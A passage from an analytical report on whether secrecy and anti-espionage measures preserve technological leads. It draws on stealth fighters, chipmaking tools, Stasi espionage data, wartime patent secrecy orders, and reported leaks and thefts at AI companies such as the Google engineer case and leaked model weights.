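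Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior. Its sides and rear were too easy to detect, and its intended engine wasn't ready, although China had spent some $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015. One of these engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. Estimates put the J-20's price at $100 million to $120 million and the F-22's at $143 million, which makes the J-20 16 to 30 per cent cheaper. Gilli and Gilli give the saving as 14 to 20 per cent, which doesn't quite match their own figures.

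### Objections, and what has happened since

Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, objected to comparing stealth with the Dreadnought in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship before Britain did but built theirs more slowly. Stealth, by contrast, came out of cutting-edge research. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel, because they too combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them more successfully than stealth.

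This is a serious problem for a study of two cases. If Britain led partly because it built quickly, Germany's speed in catching up is weak evidence of how hard copying was. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably slowly, given that its scientific principles date from the nineteenth century and technologies normally become easier to copy as they mature. Farley's other point, that China was ahead of everyone except the United States in stealth, is consistent with this reply, but it also suggests that a determined follower eventually catches up.

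The political scientist Michael Horowitz was one of the scholars the article criticised. He had written that specific technologies aren't hard to copy, and that closer ties between military and commercial technology could make weapons easier to loot. He and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), published in the same journal. Horowitz's point about commercial technology matters a good deal for AI, which companies develop mainly for ordinary customers.

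People also draw conclusions from the article that it doesn't establish. It compares the J-20 with the F-22, not with the J-20 that China would have built without the stolen files. Nobody knows how much later or worse that aircraft would have been. The dates suggest that the theft wasn't decisive, since the J-20 project was about ten years old at the first of these intrusions, and China was testing a prototype before the last one. On this reading, the United States lost its secrets but kept most of its lead, which is reassuring about the lead but makes secrecy look less important.

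The evidence in the article stops in early 2019, and Chinese aircraft have improved since. Most of the J-20s that flew at China's main air show in 2018 had Russian engines, but those at the 2021 show had Chinese ones. In 2023 a J-20 flew with two WS-15s, the engine originally intended for it. According to later reports the WS-15 is going into production, although China keeps its reliability secret. In September 2025 the Chinese navy showed a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. Two even newer Chinese prototypes, both tailless, have been flying since December 2024. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots in Chinese J-10C fighters shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales, according to American officials. The missile and sensors probably mattered as much as the aircraft.

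So the thesis has been right that catching up takes a long time. China got its stealth fighter over a decade late and the engine intended for it even later, and it found no real shortcut. The claim that the leader's superiority would last has held up less well. In 2018 an anonymous source said the engine's problems had no fundamental solution, but Chinese engineers seem to have found one since. The United States also made catching up easier by ending F-22 production in 2011.

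Better manufacturing explains part of the change, and China learned much of it legally. According to 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, foreign investment was the largest source of technology transfer, and manufacturing skill no longer held Chinese weapons back. By then Western aerospace companies had spent decades setting up factories and joint ventures in China. Preventing espionage would not have stopped China from learning through them.

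### Chipmaking know-how from TSMC and ASML

Chinese chipmakers have relied heavily on hiring people from foreign competitors. Liang Mong-song had been a senior researcher at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left for Samsung, its South Korean competitor, and in 2017 became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. By 2022 SMIC was making chips of a class that TSMC had first mass-produced in 2018. SMIC had been much further behind when Liang arrived, though no one can say how much of its progress was due to him.

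Experienced people weren't enough by themselves. By 2020 two Chinese start-ups had together hired more than 100 TSMC engineers and managers. One of them, HSMC in Wuhan, had a former TSMC head of research as its chief executive, but it ran out of money and collapsed without making any advanced chips. Liang, by contrast, could build on SMIC's working factories and nearly two decades of experience, as Slater could draw on the ironworkers of Rhode Island.

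The hardest piece of chipmaking equipment to build is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. It fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, making a very hot plasma that emits light. The mirrors that focus this light take months to make. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, which cost about $250 million each. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its EUV machines were not used to make commercial chips until 2019. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

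Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, making it much larger than ASML's machines. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The report relies on two anonymous sources with knowledge of the project, so parts of it may be wrong.

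Former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, built the machine. China had begun recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Recruits at the laboratory worked under false names, and some recognised old colleagues who were doing the same. Reuters's sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers. The laboratory also bought second-hand parts from older ASML machines, sometimes through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while a camera filmed each person's desk.

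To protect its secrets, ASML had limited EUV knowledge to selected employees, made everyone sign confidentiality agreements and won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer. He declared bankruptcy and continued his work in Beijing with government support. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track what its former employees do, and it could hardly stop retirees from remembering what they had learned there.

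By late 2026 the prototype had made no publicly known breakthrough. In July, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* still described it as years from production. She also reported that a state-owned Shanghai company planned to build about five machines of the older, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) type in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even these may depend on European parts. Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's leading DUV machine contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. In June, American officials had apparently worried that a complete EUV system might have reached China. Liu's *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (2026) reports that ASML denied having shipped one, or any part made specially for one. EUV machines weigh 180 tonnes and need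 ASML's staff to install them.

In October a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by graduates of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, has exhibited a 15-watt light source. Western light sources delivered about 10 watts in 2007 and 40 in 2013, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. That would put the company at least a decade behind, and probably more, because it seems to measure the light before some is lost on the way to the silicon. It also kept the source switched off at the exhibition. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, departs from ASML's design by using a different type of laser, segmented mirrors and wider nozzles for the tin, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026).

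Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that such announcements are meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Experts in the same article doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. China will make its first EUV chips 11 years after ASML's machines first made them commercially if the people in Shenzhen are right about 2030, and at least 17 years after if the sceptics are right.

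Either way, the people who left ASML took the most valuable secrets with them. China still faces years of work on the optics because it can't buy what it needs and nobody from Zeiss's supply chain has made up for that. As with the Soviet propellers, the embargo on hardware has done more to preserve the lead than confidentiality has. The only evidence of how much longer the lead would be if ASML's veterans had stayed retired is the word "impossible" from two anonymous sources.

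### Which of these barriers apply to AI

Stealth fighters and EUV machines are hard to copy because the work requires making thousands of exact parts with rare tools, and only people who have built them before can tell why a copy doesn't work. Copying a stolen file avoids much of this difficulty.

| Barrier | Stealth fighter or EUV machine | Stolen model weights | Stolen training method |
|---|---|---|---|
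| Making the parts | Years of precise manufacture | None, since the copy is perfect | None |
| Special equipment | Tools that few companies can make | Enough chips to run the model | Enough chips to train with it |
| Experience | Decades, spread over large teams | Little to run the model, more to improve it | A good deal, but Chinese developers have much of it |
| Finding out whether it works | Years of trials | Hours or days | At least one training run |

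Tupolev had three complete bombers to copy but still needed two years, because he had to manufacture every part. Stolen AI model weights need no manufacturing, so the J-20 is poor evidence that such weights would be hard to use.

It is less clear whether secrecy protects training methods. Gilli and Gilli trace Germany's success to capacity it already had for other purposes, such as Krupp's steelmaking and a strong chemical industry. Chinese AI developers train on the same general kind of chip as American ones, use the same free software and published research, and already build models about half a year behind American ones. Their position seems much closer to Krupp's in 1906 than to that of the Chinese aircraft industry in the 1990s. They would probably absorb a leaked method in months and find many methods without a leak.

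Chips are different, because making them involves nearly every barrier to copying in these historical cases. Military use of AI may involve them too. Gilli and Gilli expect building AI into weapons to be slow and expensive because it makes the whole weapon more complex. An air force that stole a model would still have to do that work.

Employees' tacit knowledge is most of what remains hard to steal at an AI company. Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Lohn warns that companies are now writing this knowledge down for their AI agents, which work better the more they know. If they are, it becomes easier to steal. Some people already keep "memory palaces", searchable archives of every conversation they have had with an AI system, and an intruder can copy a whole archive at once.

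Similarly, British law went on guarding artisans for too long after their skill had passed into machine tools. An AI company could make the same mistake if it vets its staff and limits their travel but keeps its AI agents' records on a poorly protected server. It will want to keep those records anyway, because they prevent the kind of loss of know-how that set the United States back ten years on its warhead material.

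Lohn's argument is plausible, but he gives no example of a thief who has learned a difficult skill this way. Records also leave out whatever nobody thought to tell the agent. The laboratory in Shenzhen could ask a retired ASML engineer follow-up questions, which a thief can't do with a folder of logs. The thief can give the logs to his own AI agent, but nobody has yet measured how well that would substitute for an engineer's answers.

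## Statistical studies of espionage, leaks and secrecy orders

Nobody knows how the J-20 would have turned out without the stolen files, because China developed it only once. Economists try to get round this by comparing many industries, companies or inventions, some of which lost more secrets than others. They need records of who learned what and when, which spy agencies and patent offices rarely release, so most of the good data are decades old.

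### East German spying in the West

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, left unusually complete records. Its informants in the West supplied 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information between 1968 and 1989, and its staff entered each one in a database with the date, the source and several keywords. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to estimate how spying affected East German industry from 1970 to 1989.

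An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes how the spying worked. Most informants were mid-level salaried employees, often engineers, and the typical one delivered only four items. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344. East German companies could also request specific items. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and Stasi agents delivered chip technology in 1988.

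To connect the reports to industries, Glitz and Meyersson assigned just over half of the 2,000 most common keywords to one or more of 16 industries. A report counted towards an industry if it had at least one of that industry's keywords. This linked 151,627 reports to an industry, and about two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics.

The authors then compared the reports with each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If two factories have the same workforce and the same machinery and one of them makes 20 per cent more, its total factor productivity is 20 per cent higher. In symbols:

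*Y = A × F(K, L)*

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (such as machines and buildings), *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity. Doubling both capital and labour doubles *F*, so any further increase in output must come from *A*. Better technology and better management both raise *A*. Prices in a planned economy are a poor guide to value, so the study uses a later reconstruction of East German output from confidential statistics.

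Their main calculation has roughly this form for each industry:

*change in the West–East productivity gap = a × earlier spy reports + b × patenting + c × starting gap + everything else*

If *a* is negative, the gap shrank more, or grew less, in industries that had received more reports for their size.

That alone wouldn't prove that the reports caused the improvement. In the 1970s East Germany's leaders set out to make the country a world leader in computing, and they invested in microchips while the Stasi infiltrated Western electronics companies. The investment might have raised productivity in electronics by itself.

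Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by using only differences in reporting that an industry's prospects probably hadn't caused. In one test they counted only reports from informants who were already active at the start of the period, before the Stasi could know which industries would do well in the 1980s. In another they used cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting, which cut off an industry's information regardless of its prospects. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. Glitz and Meyersson also found no sign that the reports helped other developed countries catch up with West Germany, as one would expect if the information went only to East Germany.

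These tests make it more likely that spying raised productivity, but some doubt remains. The researchers couldn't find out why informants stopped. If the Stasi already had many informants in electronics in 1970 because the government had long favoured the industry, the test that relies on early informants has the same problem as the simple comparison.

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same effect as an increase of about 15 per cent in East German productivity relative to West Germany's. The spying was worth roughly 10 billion euros a year.

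The result can be expressed as a lag in years by using some invented numbers. Suppose East German productivity was 40 per cent of West Germany's with spying, and therefore about 35 per cent without it. If West German productivity had always grown by 2 per cent a year, East Germany would have been about 46 years behind with spying and 53 without. Perfect Western security against two decades of theft would therefore have lengthened the lag by about seven years, or 15 per cent.

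East Germany remained far behind. In computers and electronics, where the Stasi concentrated its efforts, a West German worker produced on average about seven times as much as an East German one over the period. The gap would probably have been wider without the spying, but twenty years of reports on the industry did not come close to closing it.

Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research, which they measured by patent applications. According to the website OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage a way to keep up, but "not a strategy to become a world leader." Patents may exaggerate the displacement, because a company can hardly patent a stolen invention. But the main calculation holds patenting constant, so if East Germany would have done more research without its spies, the net gain from spying was smaller than the 13.3 per cent figure suggests.

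Two of the findings support guarding AI methods closely. Relatively few high-quality reports produced most of the gain, so a company could protect most of the value by guarding a few secrets well. The gains were also largest in industries that were already close to the West German frontier. Chinese AI developers are about half a year behind, so they are much better placed to use a stolen method than most East German factories were.

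On the other hand, East Germany had few ways to learn besides spying. The Western embargo and the Berlin Wall cut it off from most trade, foreign investment and migration. Chinese AI developers can read published papers, download open-weight models and hire people from abroad. If they fail to steal a secret method, they are more likely than East Germany was to learn it another way, so stopping spies would delay them less.

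The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives the embargo, East Germany's planned economy and changes in spying technology as reasons for caution. It still treats the result as relevant, especially to countries with strong central governments such as China. The comparison may hold for how China collects secrets, but a Chinese AI company that competes for customers has more reason to use what it gets than a state-owned East German factory did.

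The study also can't show what a single secret is worth. It measures averages over years for industries as broad as chemicals, while a method in AI can matter for a few months in a handful of companies.

### Companies that lost secrets

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers more recent thefts, using 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American companies. China benefited from about 80 per cent of them. The paper compares each victim with other companies in its industry before and after the theft began. Within five years, victims' revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40 per cent relative to those other companies.

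Spies target successful companies, which sometimes decline even without a theft. To check for this, the study looked at thefts that failed. For example, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could hand them over. If decline after success were the explanation, the companies targeted in failed thefts should have declined too, but they didn't. The comparison rests on only 38 failed attempts, however, and companies that catch a thief may be better managed than those that don't.

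The fall in research spending may be the most important result for the lead. In the delay model, a leak only speeds up the follower. If theft also leaves the leader with less money for research, the leader reaches its next method later and the lead shrinks further.

The gains to China are much harder to see. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40 per cent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained market share. Chinese exports also grew in industries where the theft had failed, so it is difficult to tell how they would have grown without it. The export results are less certain in general. A draft from three months earlier (Kao and Tadepalli 2025) put the fall at 60 per cent. Even 40 per cent seems a lot for a whole industry to lose through thefts from a few companies, though the victims are often among the largest in their industries.

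The earlier draft also found that victims lost the most revenue in industries that spend relatively little on research. Its preferred explanation is that a stolen technology does less damage if it would soon have become obsolete anyway. AI companies spend heavily on research and replace their models quickly, so by this reasoning a typical theft should cost them less than it would cost a maker of paint or plastics.

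The study covers only thefts that somebody detected and made public. It would miss a spy who passed on training methods undetected for years, the kind that worries AI companies most. It also has little information on the thieves. Only 27 cases involved a suspected company with publicly traded shares, too few to show what such companies gained. The study is therefore better evidence that theft harms its victims than of how many months it saves the thieves.

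Kao and Tadepalli found that victims hardly changed how they worked after a theft. The victims kept patenting with foreign inventors, hiring Chinese graduates in technical fields and doing business in China. They may have judged that restrictions would hurt them more than another theft. They may also have tightened security in ways that don't show up in patents or hiring records.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

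Governments have sometimes imposed secrecy on companies. From July 1940, the American Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, about one for every 25 patent applications. An inventor who received one couldn't get a patent, disclose the invention without permission or file abroad, and from 1941 could go to prison for disobeying. At the height of the war, the orders covered more than half of new patents in the fields they affected most, including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials.

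*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the effects of secrecy orders by comparing inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret only briefly. Officials had considered all of these inventions sensitive. Comparing secret inventions with public ones would be misleading, because officials picked out the more important ones for secrecy. The length of secrecy varied because the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, on 30 November 1945, apart from some 800 that mostly concerned nuclear energy. An invention filed in late 1940 could have been secret for about five years by then, while one filed in summer 1945 had been secret for only a few months.

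*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found that later patents were 15 per cent more likely to cite a secret invention filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940, and that the typical citation came two years sooner. The 1940 inventions were secret for five years longer, so each extra year of secrecy delayed follow-on work by roughly five months. Inventions that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such difference. Patent citations are an imperfect record because the Patent Office did not require them until 1947, but Gross found a similar pattern in technical vocabulary. New words from secret patents took over 20 years to catch up with new words from public ones.

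Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. In the most affected fields, the share of patents from newcomers fell by nearly 10 per cent after the war and took almost a decade to recover. Until the late 1940s, new terms from secret chemical patents were much less likely to appear in the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont, which suggests that the orders kept products off the market.

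The orders did keep inventions out of public view. New terms from secret patents rarely appeared in print during the war, and Gross found that their use in books jumped after 1945. But he measured what the public could read, which may be quite different from what foreign governments knew. Fuchs sent Moscow the design of the implosion bomb while nuclear patents were under the strictest secrecy orders.

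Gross's results partly address the dispute between supporters and opponents of AI secrecy over how much it would slow the leader. Secrecy reduced how often companies cited each other's inventions but not how often they cited their own, presumably because their engineers could go on using them. An American AI company that keeps a method to itself can also continue to build on it, but other American developers lose the chance to improve it. This kind of secrecy might therefore slow the country as a whole while doing little harm to the leading company.

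That is reassuring only about secrecy between companies. Under the strictest rules proposed for AI, researchers on one project couldn't talk to colleagues on another, so the leading company would lose some of its own follow-on work. Gross's data can't show how much. They also can't replace Aschenbrenner's assumption that tight security would slow research by 10 per cent, because delays in citation don't measure the speed of research.

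The wartime orders were harsher than commercial secrecy in that a company under an order often couldn't sell its invention, whereas an AI company can sell access to a model without explaining how it trained it. But the orders were milder for companies with wartime research contracts, which suffered less than others. These companies had the government as a customer, and perhaps they could also discuss secret work with other contractors. If so, a small group of AI developers that shared secrets with each other might avoid some of the harm from secrecy, though each additional member would be another place secrets could leak from.

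### How quickly industrial know-how leaks

The delay model requires an estimate of how long secrets normally last before they leak. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American companies. On average, rivals learned within about 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop a new product or process. Within about a year, they knew in detail how the finished product or process worked.

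Even then, copying was expensive. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) cites an earlier study by Mansfield and two colleagues, which found that imitating a product cost about two-thirds as much as developing it. The cost of absorbing the knowledge used up most of the saving one might expect from a leak.

Adams and colleagues measured how fast openly published knowledge spreads. They used 2.4 million scientific papers from 110 American universities and 230,000 from 200 companies, all published between 1981 and 1999. For each group, they estimated the most common lag between a paper's publication and its citation in a later paper. They applied the same method to the companies' patents.

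| What spread | Typical lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| News that a company had decided to develop something | 12 to 18 months | Mansfield |
| Detailed workings of a new product or process | Within about 12 months | Mansfield |
| Scientific papers within one university | 1.8 years | Adams and colleagues |
| Scientific papers between universities | About 3 years | Adams and colleagues |
| Scientific papers between companies | 3.3 years | Adams and colleagues |
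| Patented technology between companies | 4.8 years | Adams and colleagues |

Mansfield's one-year lag for secrets and the three-year citation lag for published papers measure different things. Mansfield's ends when a rival has the information, while a citation lag also includes the time someone takes to use the information in new work and publish that work. Even scientists citing their own university's papers took 1.8 years, though they could have heard about the work long before it appeared. Much of the citation lag is therefore the time that research and publication take, and AI researchers shorten it by posting papers online without waiting for a journal.

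Mansfield's figures are more useful for AI, and they suggest that leaks at the old industrial pace would be too slow to explain how closely Chinese developers follow American ones. If a method leaked after 12 months and took three more to absorb, a follower that depended on leaks would get it working 15 months after the leader did. Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, measured from release. Leaks at the old pace could explain that gap only if American companies typically had their methods working eight or nine months before releasing a model that used them. Otherwise, either AI methods leak faster than industrial know-how did in 1985, or Chinese developers get many of them without a leak.

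AI secrets may leak faster than Mansfield's figures suggest. Adams and colleagues found that science took about twice as long to reach the slowest industries as the fastest, and that it spread faster in industries whose companies did a lot of research. The leading AI developers are large research organisations working on similar problems, so they should recognise a useful idea quickly. But Mansfield's figures are averages for all kinds of information, and a company guards some things much better than others. A few large developers could keep their most valuable secrets for years even if most of what they know gets out within months.

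### Engineers who trade know-how

Some leaks are deliberate. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes how engineers at American steel minimills, small plants that make steel from scrap, helped each other with technical problems. Von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven companies, and ten of the companies reported trading know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a rival's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

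An engineer with a difficult problem would phone someone he had met at a conference. That person would help if the information was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to return the favour, but would refuse if it seemed vital to his company's position. Nobody kept accounts, but both sides expected the favours to roughly balance. Managers generally knew about the trading and approved.

Engineers could misjudge which knowledge was vital. One company had a small improvement in rolling steel that let it make a shape no other minimill could, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. It kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting, infuriating the sales department.

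Such trading may happen in many industries. Von Hippel cites a study of 102 companies in Ireland, Spain and Mexico, in which about 23 per cent of the important information behind their most significant recent innovations came from personal contact with apparent competitors. His own pilot interviews suggested that trading was common in aerospace but rare among makers of powdered metals. The steel evidence comes mostly from telephone interviews. He couldn't check what managers told him about their trading, but their separate accounts were very similar.

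If AI engineers behave the same way, routine solutions will spread between companies while the most valuable methods stay secret for longer. Some of those routine solutions could reach China indirectly. The steel managers knew that once they had told a friendly company something, they couldn't control whom it told next. A Chinese developer with good ideas of its own, unlike a weak one, would also have something to offer in exchange.

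A ban on such conversations would deprive a company of whatever it learns from them. Quanex, the one steel company that didn't trade information, also refused plant visits. It said it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed. An AI company far ahead of all its competitors could reasonably say the same, but one that is only slightly ahead probably learns a good deal from its American rivals.

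## Thefts, leaks and staff moves at AI companies

AI companies seldom discuss what they have lost, so the public record comes mostly from journalists, one criminal trial and companies' own notices. Reported losses include internal conversations, source code, hardware documents and a few models, but the record contains no confirmed theft of weights from a leading American developer.

### Internal conversations and source code

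In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff and board that April but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the breach, later wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

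Nobody outside the company knows how useful the stolen messages were. Such conversations are a good source of methods, since researchers tell each other what worked and what failed.

AI companies still hold internal conversations in ordinary office software. In October 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's account on the messaging service Slack through flaws in other companies' products. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Slack because nobody has had time to find something better. This is a second-hand account of a test, and it doesn't show that any rival got in the same way.

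In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked. Competitors could see how the program connects Anthropic's models to a user's files and tools, but they didn't get the models themselves. Lohn thinks Chinese readers of the code would have noticed a routine for poisoning models built to copy Anthropic's. A defence like this probably works best while the people copying don't know about it, so the leak may have hurt Anthropic more by exposing the defence than by revealing the program's design.

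### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the technology that makes thousands of chips act as one computer. According to The Wire China's account of the evidence at his trial, he copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He started in May 2022, the month he first spoke to a Beijing start-up called Rongshu about a job, and uploaded more than 14,000 pages in all.

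Prosecutors said that about 2,400 of those pages contained trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, its network cards and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The list does not include model weights or training methods.

Ding built very little with any of this. In April 2023 he and Rongshu's chairman pitched three of China's best-known investment firms on a system for managing large groups of chips, but none invested. One firm wanted to know much more about how the system would work. Ding then founded his own company, Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees and one part-time. It got into MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that pays $300,000 for 7 per cent of each company. Prosecutors said the product in his demonstration video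 was Google's. In November 2023 he told an audience in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computer from tens of thousands of AI chips.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, so nobody has shown that the theft saved China time. It might have done so if the files had reached a company with enough chips and engineers. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) quotes the prosecutors' claim that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

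But much of the material described chips and software that only Google uses. When Ding was job hunting, one Chinese company told his recruiter that Google's systems were so self-contained that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. Anyone trying to use his documents would face the same problem. By 2025 Huawei was selling a system that links 384 of its own AI chips, and nothing in the trial suggests that Huawei had Google's files.

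The case is more worrying as evidence about security. Google noticed nothing for a year and a half. In early December 2023 it found that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him in China. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the inquiry. Google found the rest of the files only after someone tipped it off three weeks later about his presentation in Beijing, so it might not have caught a more discreet spy. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents.

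In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found only that by late 2023, after the last uploads, Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts.

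In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Zhisuan had only three employees, so its case is little evidence for or against that claim.

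### Chinese hacking groups

Ding seems to have acted for himself. Chinese state hackers are also interested in AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which summarises reports by two companies that track them. Google reported in September 2026 that Chinese groups were seeking unpublished AI research and models. Their targets included AI developers, as well as government, military, health and media organisations that use AI.

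The security company Proofpoint found a group that had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. The specialists may know which export controls the US government is considering, which would help a Chinese company decide how many chips to stockpile, but they don't know how to train a frontier model.

Both reports describe attempts, and the magazine's summary doesn't mention any stolen frontier model. But Chinese groups have stolen from technology companies before. Lohn recalls Operation Aurora, in which hackers took intellectual property from American technology giants in 2009. He also recalls the hope around 2015 that China would agree to stop hacking for commercial gain, but hears less of that optimism now.

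He also describes a motive for theft that has little to do with catching up in AI. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model called Mythos that was very good at finding software flaws but wasn't available to the public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Anthropic also had a list of thousands of flaws it had found that nobody had yet fixed. An intruder who copied the list could use it to attack other targets immediately, without any chips for running a model.

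### Has anyone stolen model weights?

Model weights have leaked, though not those of the most closely guarded models. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta released the next version for anyone to download in July, so keeping the first one secret would have denied Chinese developers comparable weights for at most four and a half months. LLaMA was also well behind OpenAI's best model, so the leak had even less effect on the lead at the frontier.

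Something similar happened to Mistral, a French developer, in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers leaked a compressed copy of an older model. In both cases the weights got out through people who were allowed to have them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. The closest case since then may be two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group seeking money carried out the first breach, and that the thieves in the second took datasets and other AI-related material. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN), relaying Bloomberg, says the first breach exposed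 some "partially created" AI models. If so, criminals may now hold someone's unfinished weights. Neither account mentions a frontier model or China.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models on 20 November. One of its five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models and on training data that American companies sell. None of the five is about stolen weights. A committee that wanted to alarm readers would presumably have put such a theft near the top if it could, but the report also has a classified annex, which might discuss one.

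This silence is weak evidence, because a theft could easily stay out of the news. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, as Google didn't for eighteen months. A victim that does notice may keep the theft secret, as OpenAI did for over a year. Intelligence agencies that learn of a theft often have reasons not to reveal how they know.

The lack of public reports that China has stolen a frontier model's weights is only weak evidence that it hasn't, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has stolen the weights, and a 30 per cent chance that such a theft would become public. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate of theft to about 15 per cent. If thefts became public 90 per cent of the time, it should fall to about 2 per cent.

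The chance that a theft is discovered depends on what the thief does with the model. A Chinese company that released stolen weights as its own would run a serious risk of being caught, because Chinese developers mostly publish their weights and an American company could compare them with its own. Users can also notice copies, as they did in 2024 when they spotted that a model by students at Stanford was nearly identical to a Chinese one. One clue was that it could read the same ancient characters on bamboo strips. So it's fairly unlikely that any well-known Chinese open-weight model is simply a stolen American one.

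A careful thief would keep the stolen model on its own servers and use it as a research assistant, or train a new model on its answers. To outsiders, training on its answers would look like ordinary distillation. The record can't rule out either use, and these are also the ways stolen weights would most speed up a developer that already has good engineers.

### Researchers who change employers

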